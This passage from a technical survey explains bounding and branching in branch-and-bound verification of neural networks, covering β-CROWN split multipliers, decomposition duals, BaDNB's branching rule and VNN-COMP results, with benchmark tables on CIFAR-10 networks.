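A split also shrinks the set of values that the block allows, so for the same ρ, the new case's q is at least as high as that of its parent, the case it came from. Bunel and colleagues therefore start each case from its parent's multipliers. The next table shows the effect in the running example, where the best multipliers before any split are (½, ½).

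| Case | q at (½, ½) | Multipliers that give the best bound | Best bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | −3 | (½, ½) | −3 |
| Neuron 1 off | −3 | (0, ½) | −2 |
| Neuron 1 on | −3 | (½, ½) | −3 |
| Neuron 1 on, neuron 2 off | −3 | (½, 0) | −2 |
| Both on | −3 | (1, 1) | −2 |

When neuron 1 is off, the input and each neuron contribute −1 to the bound under the inherited multipliers. The B copy of ẑ₁ is −2, while the A copy is 1 + x₂, which is never negative. Supergradient ascent therefore lowers ρ₁, no matter how it breaks the tie in x₂. At ρ₁ = 0, the first neuron contributes nothing and the bound is −2. The solver doesn't need to change ρ₂.

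In a deeper network, a split can also narrow the intermediate bounds of every later layer. Recomputing them tightens the triangle relaxations but may mean computing thousands of extra bounds per case.

### Adding a multiplier for each split to a backward pass

A one-pass method such as CROWN replaces a fixed ReLU with the correct straight line, but it ignores the fact that the split also excludes some inputs. This can make the bound worse than before the split. The variant from the section on one-pass bounds,

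y′ = −ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂),

has a minimum of −2, and one pass with a lower slope of ½ finds it without any splitting. Now suppose that the verifier fixes the second neuron as on. Its line has slope 1, so the pass gives

y′ ≥ −(x₁ + x₂)/2 − 1 + (x₁ − x₂) = x₁/2 − 3x₂/2 − 1.

The minimum over the square is −3, at (−1, 1). But ẑ₂ is −2 there, so this input doesn't belong to the case.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, correct this with one multiplier β ≥ 0 per split. Let s = −1 for a neuron that the verifier fixes as on and s = +1 for one that it fixes as off. Every input in the case then satisfies sẑ ≤ 0, so adding βsẑ to the output can't increase it:

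output ≥ output + Σ βsẑ, where the sum runs over the split neurons.

A lower bound on the right-hand side over the whole input region is therefore a lower bound on the output in this case.

To compute it, Wang and colleagues work backwards one layer at a time. Suppose the pass has replaced the ReLUs of a layer with lines and reached the expression gᵀẑ plus a constant. Let S be the diagonal matrix with s for each split neuron and 0 for the others. Ignoring the constant, and treating the splits in this layer first,

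min over x in the case of gᵀẑ = min over x of max over β ≥ 0 of (g + Sβ)ᵀẑ ≥ max over β ≥ 0 of min over x of (g + Sβ)ᵀẑ.

On the right of the equals sign, x no longer has to satisfy this layer's splits. An input that violates a split makes the inner maximum infinite, so it can't be the minimiser. The inequality follows from weak duality. The pass then continues with g + Sβ in place of g, and repeats this step at the next layer it reaches.

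In the example, the extra term is −β(x₁ − x₂), which gives

y′ ≥ (½ − β)x₁ − (3/2 − β)x₂ − 1 ≥ −1 − |½ − β| − |3/2 − β|.

At β = 0 this is −3. It rises to −2 at β = ½ and stays there until β = 3/2.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with the same two pre-activations, noting that existing one-pass methods can bound x₁ + x₂ by −2 and 2 but can't use a split such as x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. That split would not narrow this range, since (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both satisfy it, but it can tighten the output bound, as with y′.

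The β terms fit into the decomposition dual. Since the coefficient of ẑ in the backward pass is −ρ, adding the multiplier gives

- ρ = c + β for a neuron that is on;
- ρ = −β for a neuron that is off.

These are exactly the values of ρ for which the neuron contributes zero to q, so β-CROWN's bound is q at particular multipliers. The decomposition dual also allows ρ < c for a neuron that is on and ρ > 0 for one that is off, with a penalty that depends on u or l. This extra freedom can help when the intermediate bounds are tighter than the relaxed earlier layers imply. However, β-CROWN, like α-CROWN, can also optimise the intermediate bounds.

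The multipliers also expose cases that contain no inputs. Suppose a network with one input x has pre-activations x − ½ and x + ½, and a case fixes the first neuron as on and the second as off. With the same β for both, the extra terms are

−β(x − ½) + β(x + ½) = β,

so the bound grows without limit as β increases, and the verifier can discard the case. A one-pass method without β may keep splitting such a case. Even when it has fixed every ReLU, it may be unable to rule the case out, which makes the verifier incomplete unless it runs a separate check.

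### The 2020 complete-verification experiment

Bunel and colleagues tested whether tighter bounds shorten the whole search. They put several bounding methods into BaBSR, an existing branch-and-bound program, and ran it on three CIFAR-10 networks: base (3,172 hidden neurons, 1,666 properties), wide (6,244 neurons, 300 properties) and deep (6,756 neurons, 250 properties). Each property compared the correct label with one wrong label, and each search had a one-hour limit.

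Each entry in the table gives the average time, the average number of cases and the share of properties that timed out.

| Bounding method | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi, triangle relaxation | 1,589 s; 1,343; 10.6% | 2,912 s; 631; 50.7% | 3,007 s; 300; 54.0% |
| DSG+ (Dvijotham dual) | 427 s; 5,313; 6.5% | 1,049 s; 4,518; 20.0% | 509 s; 1,992; 9.6% |
| Supergradient (decomposition dual) | 377 s; 5,080; 5.8% | 920 s; 4,070; 18.0% | 390 s; 1,784; 7.2% |
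| Proximal (decomposition dual) | 369 s; 4,569; 5.8% | 891 s; 3,344; 18.0% | 385 s; 1,656; 6.8% |
| Mixed-integer solver, no BaBSR | 2,036 s; –; 36.4% | 3,119 s; –; 80.0% | 2,997 s; –; 73.6% |

Replacing Gurobi with any of the dual solvers sped up verification the most. Some of the speedup comes from the hardware, because Gurobi bounded one case at a time on a single CPU, while the dual solvers bounded 200 or 300 at once on a GPU. On the wide and deep networks, however, the averages understate how long Gurobi would have needed, because more than half of its runs hit the time limit.

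The hardware problem doesn't affect the comparison between the duals. Supergradient ascent on the decomposition dual took 12% less time than DSG+ on the base and wide networks and 23% less on the deep one. The proximal method saved only another 1% to 3%. On the wide network it needed 18% fewer cases than supergradient ascent, but it spent longer on each.

### Separating bounding from branching in BaDNB

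A verifier can also reduce the number of cases by choosing better splits. BaBSR scores each ambiguous ReLU by estimating how much fixing it would change Wong and Kolter's one-pass bound. A single backward pass computes all the scores, but they don't include the effect on earlier layers. In the running example, both neurons score 1, the constant in their upper lines, so BaBSR ranks them equally.

De Palma and colleagues developed a more careful rule, Filtered Smart Branching, for their 2021 verifier BaDNB:

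1. Score all the ReLUs in one pass, with a formula that favours splits that improve both halves.
2. Keep the best candidate in each layer under this score, and the best under BaBSR's backup score.
3. For each candidate, bound both halves with Wong and Kolter's method and with CROWN, and keep the tighter result for each half.
4. Choose the candidate whose worse half has the highest bound.

BaDNB makes two more changes. It computes intermediate bounds only once, before any splitting, using either CROWN or the method of Wong and Kolter, whichever is tighter. It increases the number of proximal iterations during the search, following the rule in the section on improving the multipliers.

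De Palma and colleagues tested these changes separately, on 100 properties for each of three networks with the same layers as before. Gurobi now used six CPU cores. Each row of the table adds one change and shows the average times.

| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR with Gurobi | 1,352 s | 1,237 s | 783 s |
| Proximal bounds instead of Gurobi | 809 s | 499 s | 207 s |
| Filtered Smart Branching | 527 s | 246 s | 31 s |
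| New intermediate bounds, computed once | 329 s | 230 s | 11 s |
| Variable number of iterations (BaDNB) | 309 s | 166 s | 10.5 s |

The new bounds made the search 1.7, 2.5 and 3.8 times as fast on the three networks. The new branching rule then sped it up by a further 1.5, 2.0 and 6.6 times, so on the deep network the branching rule helped more than the bounds. These factors might have differed if the researchers had made the changes in another order. They describe the last change as a 40% reduction in time on the wide network, but the drop from 230 to 166 seconds is 28%.

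When De Palma and colleagues changed only the scoring formula, the deep network needed 12% fewer cases but 9% more time. The new scores favoured splits in earlier layers, so the program had to recompute more intermediate bounds. The full rule for choosing splits was faster than a graph neural network trained for the same task, averaging 32 seconds against 88 on the deep network.

For some properties, it helps to split on something other than a single neuron's sign. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang et al., 2026) studies properties that compare two runs of a network, such as requiring similar inputs to always give similar outputs. Its method, SABRE, splits on the sign of the difference between a neuron's pre-activations in the two runs and uses a dual formula to choose the neuron. On 817 problems, SABRE solved more instances in less time than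 methods that split individual neurons. It remains incomplete, because knowing which pre-activation is larger doesn't determine whether either ReLU is on. The result concerns the number of cases and how much each split achieves, not how long a verifier should spend on each bound.

### When a tighter bound saves time

The total running time is roughly

number of cases × time per case.

A tighter method that takes r times as long per case saves time only if it reduces the number of cases by more than a factor of r.

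A simple model gives an idea of how much tighter it has to be. Suppose that every split raises the bound by g in both halves. If the first bound falls short of the threshold by G, the search needs G/g levels of splitting and ends with 2^(G/g) cases. A method whose bounds are higher by h throughout needs h/g fewer levels, which divides the number of cases by 2^(h/g). It therefore saves time when

2^(h/g) > r, or equivalently h > g·log₂ r.

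If each split raises the bound by 0.1 and the tighter method takes 8 times as long, its bounds must be more than 0.3 higher. If each split raises the bound by 0.5, they must be more than 1.5 higher. BaDNB uses a stricter rule for adding iterations, h > gr, which requires an advantage of more than 0.8 in the first example. Some caution is sensible because the model assumes that every split is equally useful and that the advantage h is the same at every depth.

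#### The argument for many cheap bounds

Computing a tight bound wastes time if a faster, looser bound would have proved the subproblem, or if the subproblem needs further splitting even with the tight bound. Splitting can also reduce the relaxation gap, unlike extra solver iterations.

The clearest evidence comes from 773 medium-difficulty properties in the 2020 experiment. Gurobi solved all of them, and the proximal method timed out on only 0.26%, so the time limit hardly affects the averages. The proximal method needed 2.3 times as many cases as Gurobi (3,270 compared with 1,409), but each took about a twenty-fifth of the time. Overall, it was more than ten times as fast (130 seconds compared with 1,370), partly because it ran on a GPU.

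A second piece of evidence comes from runs on the same hardware. When De Palma and colleagues stopped updating the intermediate bounds after each split, the wide network needed 2.8 times as many cases (43,953 instead of 15,750), but the average time fell slightly, from 248 to 230 seconds. On the base network, the number of cases rose by 71% and the time fell by 14%.

Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound with β-CROWN was up to a thousand times as fast as versions based on linear programming. β-CROWN takes less computation than solving a linear program, but it still improves α and β over several gradient steps, unlike a one-pass method. The speedup therefore supports stopping a dual solver early rather than not using one.

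#### The argument for fewer tight bounds

In the model, the time saved grows exponentially with the gain in tightness, while the time per case increases only by a constant factor. Each case also includes steps that don't depend on the output bound, such as choosing a split and updating the intermediate bounds. The longer these steps take, the less a faster output bound speeds up the verifier.

De Palma and colleagues tested bounds that take very little compute by running BaBSR with either Wong and Kolter's bound or CROWN's, whichever was tighter. The entries again give average time, number of cases and timeouts.

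| Output bound | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass methods | 2,418 s; 725,628; 66% | 3,043 s; 736,415; 84% | 2,055 s; 382,353; 53% |
| Proximal method | 809 s; 166,478; 20% | 499 s; 80,704; 10% | 207 s; 18,140; 3% |
| Gurobi, triangle relaxation | 1,352 s; 7,014; 25% | 1,237 s; 2,737; 17% | 783 s; 848; 7% |

The one-pass methods were the slowest on every network. Dividing the average time by the average number of cases gives 3 to 5 milliseconds per case for these methods and 5 to 11 for the proximal method. The timeouts make these figures rough, but the ratio is only about 1.5 to 2. Most of the thousandfold difference from the earlier test of output bounds disappeared inside the search, probably because both versions also had to recompute intermediate bounds and process their cases in batches. Under the model, when r = 2, the tighter bound needs to gain no more than a single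 split does.

De Palma and colleagues also attribute the poor result to the one-pass method starting from scratch on each subproblem. A dual solver starts from the parent subproblem's multipliers, so it builds on work already done higher in the search tree.

Tight bounds can also take too long to compute. Gurobi needed by far the fewest cases, but each took about 0.2 to 0.9 seconds. The best choice in this experiment was an intermediate one, a dual solver that ran for a limited number of iterations.

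Results from the verifier ERAN, which combines one-pass methods with linear and mixed-integer programming on a CPU, provide some evidence that tighter methods help on hard properties. On the base network, ERAN took longer than BaDNB on average (806 seconds compared with 309) but timed out on 5 of the 100 properties instead of 7, which is a small difference. The recent results for exact linear programming on cyber-physical systems, described in the section on measuring cost, provide similar evidence.

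#### Bounding fewer of the cases

A verifier can also save time by skipping some of the bounds. Branch and bound normally computes one after every split, but most of these bounds only show that more splitting is needed. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang et al., 2026) instead fixes several ReLUs at once and bounds only the resulting case. If that bound verifies the case, a binary search finds the smallest number of those splits that would have been enough. A second version uses how fast the bound has been rising to predict how many splits are needed.

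This works best if the bound rises steadily with each split. The best bound of the triangle relaxation never falls after a split, but α,β-CROWN, the verifier built on β-CROWN, optimises its slopes again in each case and can return a looser bound than before. Ren and colleagues found this was rare. On three CIFAR-10 networks, at least 99.7% of cases had a bound no worse than their parent's. Drops were more common on one MNIST network, where the figure was 96.6% and 28% of paths through the search contained at least one drop. A verifier can avoid these drops by keeping the parent's bound, which is also valid for the smaller case.

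On 500 problems from MNIST and CIFAR-10, the method reduced average verification time by 17% to 30%, depending on the network. It is faster because it computes fewer bounds, so combining it with a faster dual solver could reduce the time further.

### What competitions compare

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) tests whole verifiers, so its results reflect both the time per case and the number of cases. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the organisers ran every tool on Amazon's cloud and used standard formats for networks and properties. The 2025 competition had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that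 the tools ran on machines of equal cost and that teams had to choose their settings before the final test sets became public. These rules avoid two weaknesses of the 2020 experiment, which used unequal hardware and tuned solvers on some of the test images.

α,β-CROWN won the 2021 competition with the highest total score. It uses backward passes with optimised slopes and split multipliers, and Ren and colleagues still used it as a state-of-the-art verifier in 2026. The two best tools on a group of larger CIFAR-10 networks in 2020 also relied on one-pass bounds. VeriNet combined them with branch and bound, while nnenum combined them with linear programming and a search through the network's linear pieces.

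De Palma and colleagues used those networks, which have 16,643 and 49,411 hidden neurons, to test how BaDNB scales. On the smaller one, BaDNB averaged 211 seconds and left 5% of properties unresolved, compared with 846 seconds and 23% for VeriNet. On the larger one, BaDNB averaged 667 seconds and left 14% unresolved, compared with 1,225 seconds and 34% for VeriNet. The comparison exaggerates BaDNB's advantage, because BaDNB had an hour for each property and VeriNet had only five minutes, and the researchers counted each property VeriNet left unresolved as a full hour.
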